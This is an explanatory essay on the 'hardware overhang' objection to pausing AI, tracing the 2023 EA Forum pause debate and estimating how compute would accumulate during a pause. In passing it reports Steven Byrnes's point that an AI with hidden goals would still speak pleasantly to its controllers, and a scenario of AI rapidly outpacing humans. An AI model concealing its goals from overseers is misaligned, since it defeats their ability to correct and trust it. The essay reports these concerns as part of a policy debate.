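# The hardware overhang objection to pausing AI, and the 2023 EA Forum pause debate

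## The objection and the 2023 debate

The hardware overhang objection is an argument against pausing the development of advanced AI. A pause stops developers from training larger models, but chip makers keep producing better and cheaper chips, and researchers keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, developers can use all these improvements at once, and AI may improve within months by an amount that would otherwise have taken years. If sudden jumps are more dangerous than gradual progress, the pause has increased the risk. Nora Belrose, a researcher at the nonprofit AI lab EleutherAI, gave the best-known version in September 2023, during a week of debate on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Others had made related arguments before, and "overhang" already had several meanings.

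### Terms

Developers train a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 by using thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust the numbers inside the model until it predicts its data well. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inference is running the finished model, and a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the training compute. Price-performance is how much calculation a dollar of chips buys. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute.

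In this debate, a pause is a rule that stops training runs above a set size or capability. Its supporters disagree about how long it should last and whether it should also cover chip production, and the question about chips matters a good deal. A hardware overhang (or compute overhang) is the gap between the computing power developers are using to train AI and what they could quickly use if governments allowed it.

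Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, describes a fast takeoff as one where the discovery of a single missing insight takes AI directly from well below human level to human level or higher. In a slow takeoff, each generation of AI speeds up research somewhat more than the last. Alexander points out that the names are misleading, because a "slow" takeoff can be over quickly. The size of each step matters more to the overhang argument than when takeoff ends.

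### Where the word came from

The term "overhang" predates its use in arguments about pausing AI. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote of a "computing overhang" in a 2012 paper, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed "hardware overhang" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes a scenario in which chips keep improving on schedule while the software for general intelligence proves very hard to write. By the time somebody writes it, cheap computing power is plentiful. The new AIs can copy themselves across it until they outnumber people, and each might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person. *Hardware overhang* (2018), an entry by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, likewise defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware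 to run many powerful systems exists before the software does.

That picture suits a world in which AI is held back by a missing idea, but it suits large language models less well because training them takes enormous amounts of compute. As training became the bottleneck, people began to use "overhang" for chips that could go into a larger training run. The older usage survives. The *Computing Overhang* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, describes new algorithms that suddenly exploit existing computers far more efficiently. Others speak of a "capability overhang", meaning abilities that models already have but nobody has yet drawn out.

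By 2023 the term had caused enough confusion that Zach Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo “compute overhang”*, advised people to drop it or define it every time. He had asked friends what it meant and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this definition was useless without specifying how good the methods are, since arbitrarily good methods would need very little hardware. He suggested instead that an overhang exists "to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up".

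The distinction matters because training a model takes so much more compute than running it that a developer who has just finished a training run can usually run a great many copies, with or without a pause. An objection to pausing must therefore use Stein-Perlman's sense, in which a pause widens the gap.

### Christiano and Altman

The first of the 2023 arguments was about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), not chips or a pause. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rate highly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was defending the work he had done on RLHF at OpenAI, which he left in 2021. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, and critics complained that RLHF had sped up AI development by making AI more useful and profitable.

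Christiano replied in January 2023 that holding back RLHF would have gained little. Without it, people would "implicitly underestimate the capabilities of AI systems for longer", which would slow progress at first and bring "faster and more abrupt change later as people realize they've been wrong". This is the capability overhang argument. He also argued that if safety-minded people manage to slow spending on training, it will grow faster later from a lower base, and he would rather see the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. Both arguments rested on his view that most of the useful safety work will happen once researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous. He thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of slowing down by avoiding RLHF.

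*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a reply from the London AI safety company Conjecture, disputes the distinction Christiano needed between using up an overhang of abilities and discovering new ones. Conjecture's staff argued that nobody can tell in practice where one ends and the other begins, and that if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration this way, the accelerations would add up.

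A month later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, applied the idea to the company's strategy. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) he sorted futures by whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI generally smarter than humans) comes soon or late, and whether takeoff is slow or fast. He wrote that "many of us" thought the safest combination was AGI soon and a slow takeoff. Shorter timelines seemed easier to coordinate around, and they seemed more likely to lead to a slow takeoff because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

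Altman did not explain the mechanism, and readers on LessWrong had trouble understanding it. One objected that if AGI came very soon, companies would still have plenty of room to buy more chips, so the overhang would be large. Another gave what is probably the intended reading, which is that if AGI were delayed by ten years, chips would have improved so much that it might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. If the first AGI instead needs nearly all the compute anyone can get, its owner cannot make it ten times larger the next month.

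Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz (2023) made the same case for hurrying at greater length in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. They also used it to argue against pausing, writing that a moratorium on large training runs "directly translates to a larger compute overhang". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who want AI development stopped, call the case for hurrying "a pretty bad argument" in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* (2025), on the companion site to their book.

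### The charge against Altman

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, Garrison Lovely (2024) compared the plan with Altman's essay from the year before. If scarce compute keeps takeoff slow, making it plentiful undermines Altman's own safety case for moving fast. Lovely did not expect Altman to raise the money, but calculated that even one percent of it would nearly double annual spending on chip-making equipment. A commenter on *Planning for AGI and beyond* was harsher, saying the chip plan made the overhang argument look like "a post-hoc rationalization" of what Altman wanted to do anyway.

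Altman answered critics of the plan in general. *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024, *Fortune*) reports that he told them they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks predicting failure. This reply does not address the point about overhang.

Some of Lovely's readers offered a better defence. They argued that an overhang is computing power nobody is using for AI, so if every new chip goes straight into an AI cluster, developers learn from each increase as it comes and no overhang builds up. That is right by Stein-Perlman's definition. But anyone who argues this gives up Altman's claim that AGI should come early *because* compute would still be scarce, and one of the defenders retreated somewhat when another reader pressed this point. Lovely noted in 2025 that OpenAI had since secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute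 deals.

So the charge of inconsistency looks fair, and it is awkward for OpenAI, but it has no bearing on whether pauses backfire. It also doesn't apply to Belrose, who was not raising money for chip factories.

### The letter and the debate week

Pausing AI became a public question in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, who eventually included thousands of scientists and business people, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In September, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised the AI Pause Debate on the EA Forum. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), the standard summary of the debate, Scott Alexander reports that all the participants thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about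 what a pause was, whether it could work and whether it would help. They roughly agreed that in a successful pause, governments would ban models above some threshold, such as GPT-4's training compute, leave smaller ones legal, track high-performance chips, and refuse to export those chips to countries that did not join the pause.

Alexander sorts the opinions into five camps. The "simple pause" would last six months, as the letter proposed, or some other fixed period. Many participants had signed the letter, but the organisers could find nobody to defend it. An anonymous researcher at a major lab preferred what Alexander calls a "surgical pause", which would start just before AI becomes dangerous and last as long as the leading developers' head start allows. David Manheim and Thomas Larsen wanted a pause tied to regulation, with an agency that would examine frontier models much as the US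 Food and Drug Administration examines drugs. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop, and Holly Elmore, who urged activists to take the case to the public, had something similar in mind. Belrose argued against any pause.

Two essays fit the scheme less well. Matthew Barnett feared that a pause would last much longer than its planners intended, and would then either collapse, releasing the overhang, or need increasingly harsh international pressure to continue. Quintin Pope worried mainly about AI concentrating power, and opposed rules that would favour a few large companies.

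Alexander explained compute overhang as an objection to the simple pause. A pause might slow algorithmic progress slightly, since researchers would have fewer large models to test ideas on, but it would not slow hardware progress. Progress that would have been spread over six months would then arrive in "one giant jump". It is fairly clear that a pause would have this effect, but not how large the jump would be. By Belrose's own figures, the jump from hardware alone would be small.

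### Belrose's essay

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) argues that alignment, the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operators want, depends on feedback. Nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so researchers need to observe what a model does and correct it. A pause would limit them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align quite well. She expected a pause to resemble the years before GPT-3 (2020), when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. In her view, their theorising did little good and left behind some misleading ideas.

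Other participants disputed this part most. Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom got some things right and even described something like the direction alignment research later took. Steven Byrnes and others objected that good behaviour in a language model proves little, because an AI with hidden goals would also say pleasant things to the people controlling it.

Belrose next argues that a fast takeoff is more dangerous than a slow one. In a slow takeoff, each system is only modestly stronger than the last, and researchers can use well-tested models to help align the new one. In a fast takeoff, they have little time to notice a fault and may be unable to correct it. Belrose thinks almost all of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from fast takeoff, but she treats the danger as a matter of degree, so even a "kinda discontinuous" future is worse than a smooth one. She also thinks slow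 takeoff is the default, because a model's capabilities grow as a power law in its training compute, so each further gain takes more compute than the one before.

She then asks what kind of pause governments would adopt in practice. She expects it to leave out some countries, because those that refuse to join stand to gain economically and militarily. She also expects it to leave out hardware. Neither the FLI letter nor the campaign group PauseAI's proposal included a ban on developing new chips. Such a ban would be much harder to pass, since graphics processors (GPUs) are used in games consoles and scientific computers as well as AI clusters.

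The numbers come in at this point. Belrose takes the price-performance of GPUs to double every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021. After *t* years a dollar then buys 2^(*t*/2.5) times as much calculation:

- after ten years, 2^4, or 16 times as much;
- after twenty years, 2^8, or 256 times as much.

If governments lift the pause all at once, developers can immediately put all of this gain into training, causing a "rapid and fairly discontinuous" rise in capabilities. For the six-month pause in the FLI letter, the same formula gives 2^0.2, or about 15 percent more calculation per dollar, which seems too little to cause a fast takeoff. Her argument has force against pauses that last many years, but at this rate of improvement, chips give little reason to fear a short one.

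The jump in capability after a pause would also be smaller than the sixteenfold jump in compute, because of the same power law that leads Belrose to expect slow takeoff.

She also argues that capabilities would keep improving during a pause on training, because cheaper hardware strengthens existing models. A model gives better answers when it can try many ideas, compare them and check its work, all of which is inference. People often leave this point out when they retell the argument. It is in slight tension with her opening claim, since alignment researchers would have stronger systems to study during the pause.

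Belrose grants that lifting the pause gradually would help avoid the jump, but argues that the hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. Suppose a ten-year pause is followed by a five-year phase-out, at the end of which developers may use any hardware on the market. If compute normally doubles every thirty months, it will have doubled six times over those fifteen years. Permitted compute would have to go through all six doublings during the five-year phase-out, or one every ten months. After a pause of *P* years and a phase-out of *R* years, permitted compute grows at (*P* + *R*)/*R* times the usual rate, so growth is close to normal only if the phase-out is much longer than the pause.

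The calculation assumes that the limit must eventually catch up with the market. A government could instead let the limit rise at the ordinary rate from where it stood, and stay behind permanently. Belrose doubts that a government would be this patient, because countries outside the pause would be gaining on it. Their progress would set a deadline, and she expects the end of the pause to be rushed or haphazard. But this reply is in tension with the rest of the argument. The more those countries use the new chips to train AI, the fewer chips lie idle worldwide, and the more the end of the pause looks like the paused countries catching up with a frontier that had kept moving.

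Much of her case does not involve overhang at all. She predicts that:

- illegal labs would train models on computers in countries outside the pause;
- the least safety-conscious researchers would leave for labs based there;
- safety research would wait on government approval;
- companies would find loopholes in the definition of a frontier model;
- relations between countries inside and outside the pause could deteriorate as far as war.

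A worldwide pause would avoid some of this, but she opposes that too, because she thinks any institution strong enough to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. In a note added to the essay, she calls her opposition "disjunctive", meaning that she thinks a good global pause is unlikely and would expect harm from one even if it were possible. Rejecting the overhang argument entirely answers her charge about fast takeoff, but not her other two main charges, that a pause would damage alignment research and push AI work to places with laxer rules.

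Some commenters under the essay said she was attacking a straw man, because the pause they had in mind would involve more than one country and would be used to build institutions that reduce risk after it ends. In a milder forecast of the aftermath, progress catches up gradually and only in part, so powerful AI comes later but the most critical period is shorter. Elmore, PauseAI and Stein-Perlman each addressed the overhang argument itself.

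### Christiano's position in October 2023

Christiano had argued in January that slowing down can make later change more abrupt, but he still saw a case for a pause. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023), he wrote that in an ideal world the safest course would probably be to pause at once until developers were better prepared. The same post defends responsible scaling policies, in which a company states which dangerous capabilities would require it to add protections, and when it would stop.

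He believed risk would fall significantly further under a global, long-lasting and effectively enforced pause that included a moratorium on developing and producing some kinds of computing hardware. He did not want this to be the only option considered. It would have major drawbacks, and he thought governments were unlikely to adopt it without much clearer evidence of serious risk.

Christiano was much less sure about a pause that covered only large training runs in the West and didn't limit new hardware. He thought its effects on catastrophic risk would be "more ambiguous" because it would lead to "faster catch-up growth in a later period with more hardware" and drive development into laxer jurisdictions. Belrose makes the same two objections more strongly. Both writers object to a pause that leaves out hardware, and Christiano proposes limiting new hardware too.

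He also suggested other ways for governments to slow AI development. They could require new protections before anyone trains a larger model, even if that meant a temporary halt, or limit how fast training compute grows so that society can adjust more gradually. Altman's February essay similarly proposes that the most advanced projects agree at some point to limit the growth of the compute they use for new models. Neither man thought the danger of an overhang was a reason to let training grow without limit.

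When a reader questioned the passage on the West, Christiano replied that a pause in the United States alone would slow AI materially, but that progress would afterwards bounce back towards its old path. He did not know whether it would recover 10, 50 or 90 percent of the lost ground, which for a one-year pause would leave AI about eleven months, six months or five weeks behind that path. He also thought a year of pause in 2023 was worth little compared with a year of pause later on.

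## Theory: when a pause would end in a jump

Christiano could not say how much of the progress lost during a pause AI would later recover. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman describes the two extremes for a five-year pause. In one model, developers return at once to the curve they would have been on without the pause. In the other, they resume at the old rate from where they stopped, and AI stays five years behind. Jeffrey Heninger's *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes a worry close to the first model, that after a worldwide five-year ban ends completely, capabilities would grow extremely fast until they were back on trend.

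Stein-Perlman thought the answer was somewhere in between, but did not know where. Developers learn by training models, and a 10^28 FLOP run would go better for a company that had completed a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. AI progress also leads to more progress, because new models help with research, earn money for larger runs, attract investors and researchers, and produce useful data. A pause holds all of this back. Frightening abilities could have the opposite effect by turning governments or the public against AI, but he judged that the feedback speeds progress on balance. Developers would therefore struggle to return fully to the old curve.

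In a reply to Belrose, Stein-Perlman also doubted that the cost of compute limited the largest training runs. He asked why, in 2023, nobody had spent a billion dollars on training a language model, and why developers had only recently passed ten million. He guessed that returns diminish sharply once a run is more than a hundred or so times larger than those behind established models, or that engineers could not yet make enough chips work together. If so, cheaper chips alone would not let developers train far larger models on the day a pause ended. But the sixteenfold gain Belrose expected from ten years of better hardware is below that hundredfold threshold, and engineers could keep improving the connections between chips during a pause that limited only training.

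### A worked example

Suppose capability rises by one level a year, AI becomes dangerous at level 10, and a five-year pause begins at level 5. In the years spent below level 8, which we call early years, safety researchers have only fairly weak systems to study. In the years spent between levels 8 and 10, which we call late years, they can study systems close to the dangerous ones. Let *w* be the number of early years that are as useful for safety work as one late year.

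| Progress after the pause | Early years | Late years | The pause helps safety work if |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No pause) | 3 | 2 | |
| Full jump to the old curve | 5 | 0 | *w* is below 1 |
| Twice the old speed | 6.5 | 1 | *w* is below 3.5 |
| The old speed | 8 | 2 | always |

Without a pause, researchers get the equivalent of 3 + 2*w* early years. If progress is twice as fast after the pause, they get the five years of the pause, another year and a half while AI climbs from level 5 to level 8, and one late year, for a total of 6.5 + *w*. This is more than they get without a pause if *w* is below 3.5. With a full jump, AI reaches level 10 on the same date as it would have without a pause, so the pause only replaces two late years with two early ones.

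If only the chips improve, doubled speed is a reasonable middle case. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) assumes that the speed of AI research rises with the square root of the compute used, so four times the compute doubles the speed. At Belrose's rate of hardware improvement, a dollar buys four times as much calculation after five years. But Gan also assumes that a developer's total compute doubles every six months, even during a pause. After five years it would have grown about a thousandfold, making research 32 times as fast at a given level of capability, which is almost a full jump. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether companies keep buying chips during the pause, as well as on how fast the chips improve.

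The date of the pause matters too. If it began at level 8, researchers would have five years with nearly dangerous systems instead of two, and would be better off even after a full jump. A one-year pause at level 5 would achieve nothing if a full jump followed, because AI would jump to level 6 and researchers would have three early years and two late ones, as before.

All of this counts only the time available for safety work, but Belrose also thinks a jump is dangerous in itself. Gan's model leaves this out because it makes the danger of advancing depend on how far AI advances, not how fast. Faster progress increases the total risk only if the monthly risk rises more than proportionally with speed. If progress is twice as fast and the monthly risk doubles, the same advance takes half as long and the total risk is unchanged.

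### What a late year is worth

Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz gave several reasons for thinking that *w* is above 1, although neither fully accepted the argument for hurrying that they based on it. One is Christiano's point that most of the useful safety work may have to wait for very powerful systems. Another is that governments often regulate in response to events and need time to write and pass rules after powerful AI comes into use. A third is that the public adapts to AI by living with it. Belrose expressed a low opinion of alignment research before GPT-3 in *AI pause will likely backfire*, which implies that early years are worth little.

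Nobody has measured *w*. The host of The Inside View suggested in passing, in the early 2024 interview *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, that alignment researchers had become ten times as efficient since 2019. If *w* were 10, the five-year pause followed by doubled speed would be worth 16.5 early years, compared with 23 without a pause. The pause would be worth more only if progress afterwards were less than about 28 percent faster than before. Elmore accepted that the trend might continue, but thought trying to time a pause by it was doomed.

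Two people can agree about the size of the jump and still disagree about the pause. Stein-Perlman agreed that time near the end is worth more, but told Belrose he would accept a small overhang in exchange for a moderate delay. He was more pessimistic than Belrose about alignment, and more optimistic that current research would help with powerful AI.

### Whether the chips would pile up

Elmore's main answer to the overhang argument was that a pause would cut demand for chips. AI data centres were by far the main use for advanced chips, and she didn't think other buyers could replace them, since "there's only so many Pixar movies". The supply chain is also fragile and hard to run. The host wondered whether engineers might design better chips on paper during a pause and release them soon after it ended. Elmore thought the hard part was making chips rather than coming up with ideas for them,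 though she recommended asking an expert.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, which the LessWrong user RobertM wrote in August 2023 and published later, extends this argument to the other inputs to AI development. During a pause, companies would invest less in chip research, chip factories, algorithms, and tools for large training runs, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of this work has to happen in order, so after a pause it might take developers nearly as long as it would have without one. RobertM expects a sharp jump only if a pause holds back a single input while the rest keep growing.

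How far demand for chips would fall depends on what the pause covers. Under a cap on the largest training runs, companies could still sell access to existing models and would need chips to run them. Some of RobertM's readers added that research on smaller models would continue and new companies might invest more, because the leading companies could no longer get further ahead.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a slowdown that could leave demand largely intact. It was written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours "pacing", or slowing frontier AI development by degrees instead of stopping it. Companies would limit the share of compute they spend on making AI more capable and move the rest to customers and safety research. In the paper's illustration, the capabilities share falls from 64 to 19 percent, while the share serving customers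 rises from 19 to 51 percent. The reallocated chips would stay in use, but a company could move many of them back to capabilities research when the limit ended. They are an overhang by Stein-Perlman's definition, and Elmore's point about demand gives little reason to expect a smaller one.

RobertM also cited the 2023 chip shortage as very strong evidence against a jump. This seems wrong, because developers wanted more chips than manufacturers could supply, and a pause on training would give manufacturers time to catch up.

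His point about timing is better. If takeoff without a pause would have lasted a couple of years, researchers lose much time with powerful systems only if developers use up the overhang within months, or a year at most. Developers need time to install chips, learn to use them together and find out what goes wrong in a very large run, so an instant return to the old curve is unlikely. These delays do not rule out doubled speed, though, and in the example that is enough for researchers to lose one of their two late years.

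### Better algorithms

Elmore called algorithmic progress the most serious technical objection to a pause. As methods improve, a fixed limit on compute allows stronger models, so regulators would have to control more computers to keep the same models out of reach. She wanted any pause law to provide for monitoring algorithms, though she accepted that this would be harder than monitoring chips.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports building the ability to restrain AI. But he also argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that any compute that escapes the restrictions becomes more powerful as algorithms improve, which may limit how long countries that distrust each other can sustain an agreement. He lists overhangs among the ways restraint could do more harm than good, since society would not have adapted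 to the accumulated progress.

Some of this progress would arrive during the pause, because developers could use the new methods at once on models below the limit. The jump at the end would come from applying those methods to much larger runs. Stein-Perlman doubted that companies would make up for smaller runs by finding better algorithms faster. Researchers cannot easily switch from scaling up training to improving algorithms, and some improvements appear, or become worthwhile, only at large scale. If he is right, a cap on training slows algorithmic progress somewhat, but nobody in this debate claims that a cap would stop it.

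### A pause with no end date

The example assumes that the pause ends after five years whether or not AI has become safe. Elmore instead asks for an indefinite global pause on training AI more advanced than today's, which governments would lift only once they knew how to proceed safely. As Stein-Perlman explained, a cap on training leads to faster progress later only if it ends suddenly or developers evade it, *and* they can then largely catch up. While a cap holds, it doesn't matter what developers would do without it.

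The campaign group PauseAI takes a similar position in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*. It quotes Belrose's passage on hardware overhang and calls the overhang a serious concern. It also supports pausing relevant improvements in computing hardware, and says that nobody should resume until there is broad agreement on how to build aligned AI "no matter how powerful". PauseAI would let regulators approve some larger training runs if researchers could show that the runs were safe, so that researchers could keep learning from stronger systems.

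If governments could carry this out, it would answer Belrose's argument about the jump, because chips would not improve much and developers would resume only when a jump was safe. But it would be hard to know when a jump was safe. Researchers who had worked only with weaker models would have to judge how their methods would perform on much stronger ones, which is the kind of inference Belrose distrusts. Approved runs would help, but each would also bring AI closer to the level the pause is meant to prevent.

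If compute accumulates during an indefinite pause, the build-up that would cause a jump afterwards also gives countries a reason to end the pause early. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to stop advancing but keep adding compute. The weaker country starts six months behind and would need twelve months to catch up in secret. After two years of the pause, it would need only 5.74 months, even though the gap in capability is unchanged. Each side therefore has less time to respond to cheating and must spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth keeping for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures follow from assumed values and are not forecasts, but the mechanism supports PauseAI's demand that a long pause cover chips.

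Stein-Perlman pointed out that if governments stopped training runs just below the level of AGI, developers might still reach AGI during the pause through better algorithms and more inference. The pause would then not end in a jump, because dangerous AI would already have arrived.

### Whether progress would be smooth without a pause

RobertM separates the claim that overhang makes a pause less useful than it looks from the claim that overhang makes a pause harmful. The delay is the direct effect of a pause, and the faster progress afterwards is a side effect. He thinks that anyone who expects the side effect to outweigh the delay has to show it. The example partly supports him, since a pause always helps if progress then resumes at its old speed. But the side effect can also outweigh the delay under assumptions that are not far-fetched, such as doubled speed and a *w* of 10. His presumption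 is a sensible place to start, but settling the question requires some estimate of both the speed after the pause and *w*.

He also objects that the overhang argument depends on where the dangerous level falls. If AI becomes dangerous at level 7 instead of 10, it gets there in two years without a pause and in at least five with one, even if a full jump follows. If the dangerous level is 15, the jump from 5 to 10 ends well before it, and researchers have as many early and late years as they would have had without the pause. A jump reduces their late years only when it carries AI through the levels just below the dangerous one, and nobody knows where those levels are.

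Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky question whether the late years would exist. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* they argue that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee to human intelligence was gradual for the creatures going through it, but too fast for other animals to adapt. Likewise, an AI that needed a large share of the world's computers might invent algorithms and chips that soon allowed a thousand smarter-than-human AIs to think thousands of times faster than people. Using every chip as soon as it is made would not prevent such a jump.

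If progress would be abrupt even without a pause, pausing looks better. Suppose that AI normally passes from level 8 to level 10 in two months instead of two years. With a five-year pause followed by a full jump, researchers lose only those two late months and gain two early years, so the pause helps unless a late year is worth more than twelve early ones. Similarly, in Gan's scenario the second half of the capability range takes about three months out of eighteen. But each late month may be worth more when there are fewer of them, which would also raise *w*. Soares and Yudkowsky were also answering people who wanted to hurry. Their argument undermines Belrose's hope of smooth progress without a pause, but it does not show that a jump after a pause would be harmless.

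They also reject the premise behind a high *w*. They think nobody is close to knowing how to make an AI that reliably cares about what its designers want, and that building stronger AIs sooner does not solve that problem. Someone who agrees has little reason to give up early years for late ones.

### The pause governments might adopt

Most of these replies depend on a pause that is global, covers chips and has no fixed end, but governments may adopt only a cap on training. PauseAI admits that it should expect a political compromise, and that the result might be worse than no pause, as with a national pause or a badly enforced international one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", although he favours pacing. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the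 remark and disagrees. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then seek an international agreement.

Bostrom (2026) restates the overhang objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for this weaker kind of pause, in which hardware and algorithms keep improving. He warns of a "massive compute and/or algorithm overhang" when the pause ends, and adds that the world would have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems. In a more extreme version, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, and nobody can govern them any more.

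Bostrom lists this as one of fourteen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong, and he does not estimate how likely any of them is. One supporter of a pause replied that a pause that ended in a jump would be a failed pause, because a successful one would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. That is true by definition, but governments have to choose before they know which kind of pause they will get. The same supporter made a better argument about adaptation, which was that people would keep getting used to existing AI systems because those systems would stay in use, though people would still have no chance to adapt to the capability levels that a jump skipped.

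Bostrom judges by the interests of people alive today and recommends moving quickly to AGI, then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully. He expects a burst of progress on safety in the first weeks and months of that pause, because researchers would have the system itself to study. In most of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts between a few months and a few years. Compute would still quadruple each year of the pause at the rate Gan assumes, but all of that time would be late time.

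## Measurements: how much would pile up during a pause

Over a five-year pause, Belrose's rate gives a fourfold gain and Gan's gives a thousandfold gain. The figures differ so much because Belrose counts only the improvement in chips, while Gan also counts the extra chips companies buy. Neither figure includes the further gains from better methods.

### Cheaper chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, has the most detailed recent data on chip prices. It added up the computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, covering 24 kinds of chip, and divided it by their cost in constant dollars. This measure of price-performance rose by 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Belrose's doubling every 2.5 years is slower, at about 32 percent a year.

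At the newer rate, a dollar buys 7.3 times as much computation after five years (4.7 to 12.6 times at the ends of the interval) and 54 times as much after ten years, compared with Belrose's ten-year figure of 16. After a six-month pause, a dollar still buys only 22 percent more.

Three years is a short period, and the growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016, an increase of about 49 percent a year. These figures use the manufacturers' listed peak speeds, and speeds on real workloads can differ a good deal.

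A cap on training would not stop chips from getting cheaper, because companies would still want better chips to run existing models. But prices might fall more slowly if chip makers cut their research, as RobertM expected them to.

### More chips

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, five years of growth would multiply it by about 3,100 (5^5). Most of this growth comes from higher spending, as the cost of training has been rising 3.5-fold a year.

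A developer could start a run 3,100 times larger on the day a pause ended only if the chips already existed. Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 100-fold in five years, so training runs could grow 3,100-fold only if the largest runs used a share of that stock about 32 times larger than before.

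Developers have some room to do that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. A developer can also put more of its chips into a single run, or train for longer. But if the two leaders kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, they would use about 80 percent of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the stock did. So the growth curve that developers would try to rejoin after a long pause would probably have flattened even without the pause.

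Even 100-fold growth in the stock would be very expensive. Chips improve by 49 percent a year, so increasing computing power 2.5-fold each year requires spending to rise by about 68 percent a year, close to the 70 percent rate at which large cloud companies have been raising their investment. Five more years of such growth would multiply spending by 13. Epoch AI expects total investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output, so spending would reach about an eighth of current world output. That seems out of reach unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster.

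What companies spend during the pause therefore matters more than how fast chips improve. The table covers a five-year pause starting at the end of 2025. The stock tripled in 2025, so it ended the year one and a half times as large as that year's purchases. The calculation assumes price-performance keeps rising by 49 percent a year and no chips wear out.

| Yearly spending on AI chips during the pause | Stock of AI compute after five years |
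|---|---|
| Nothing | No larger than before |
| A quarter of the 2025 level | About 4 times as large |
| The 2025 level | About 14 times as large |
| Rising 68 percent a year | About 100 times as large |

Chips wear out, and Epoch AI estimates that they typically last between three and six years. If they last only three years, level spending gives about 10 times the compute instead of 14. If nobody makes new chips for five years, much of the old stock will wear out, and developers will end the pause with less compute than they started with.

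Construction also affects how quickly developers could use an overhang. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, takes about two years to build. If companies stopped building during a pause, developers would face the kind of delay RobertM expected. If they kept building, the chips would already be running when the pause ended, and their owners could move many of them to training much sooner. However, chips spread over many sites are harder to combine in one large run.

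### Whether customers would keep buying

Elmore's argument that a pause would cut demand for chips depends on how much of that demand comes from developing new models. OpenAI, which has around a billion users, split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research had taken a larger share the year before. Anthropic still spent most of its compute budget on research and training in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

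The five largest developers had the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million in use worldwide. If they all divided their compute as OpenAI did, their research used about a fifth of the world's AI compute. A cap on large training runs would affect less than that, because most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of models, according to Epoch AI's estimates. For spending to fall by three quarters, as in the second row of the table, many ordinary customers would have to stop buying too.

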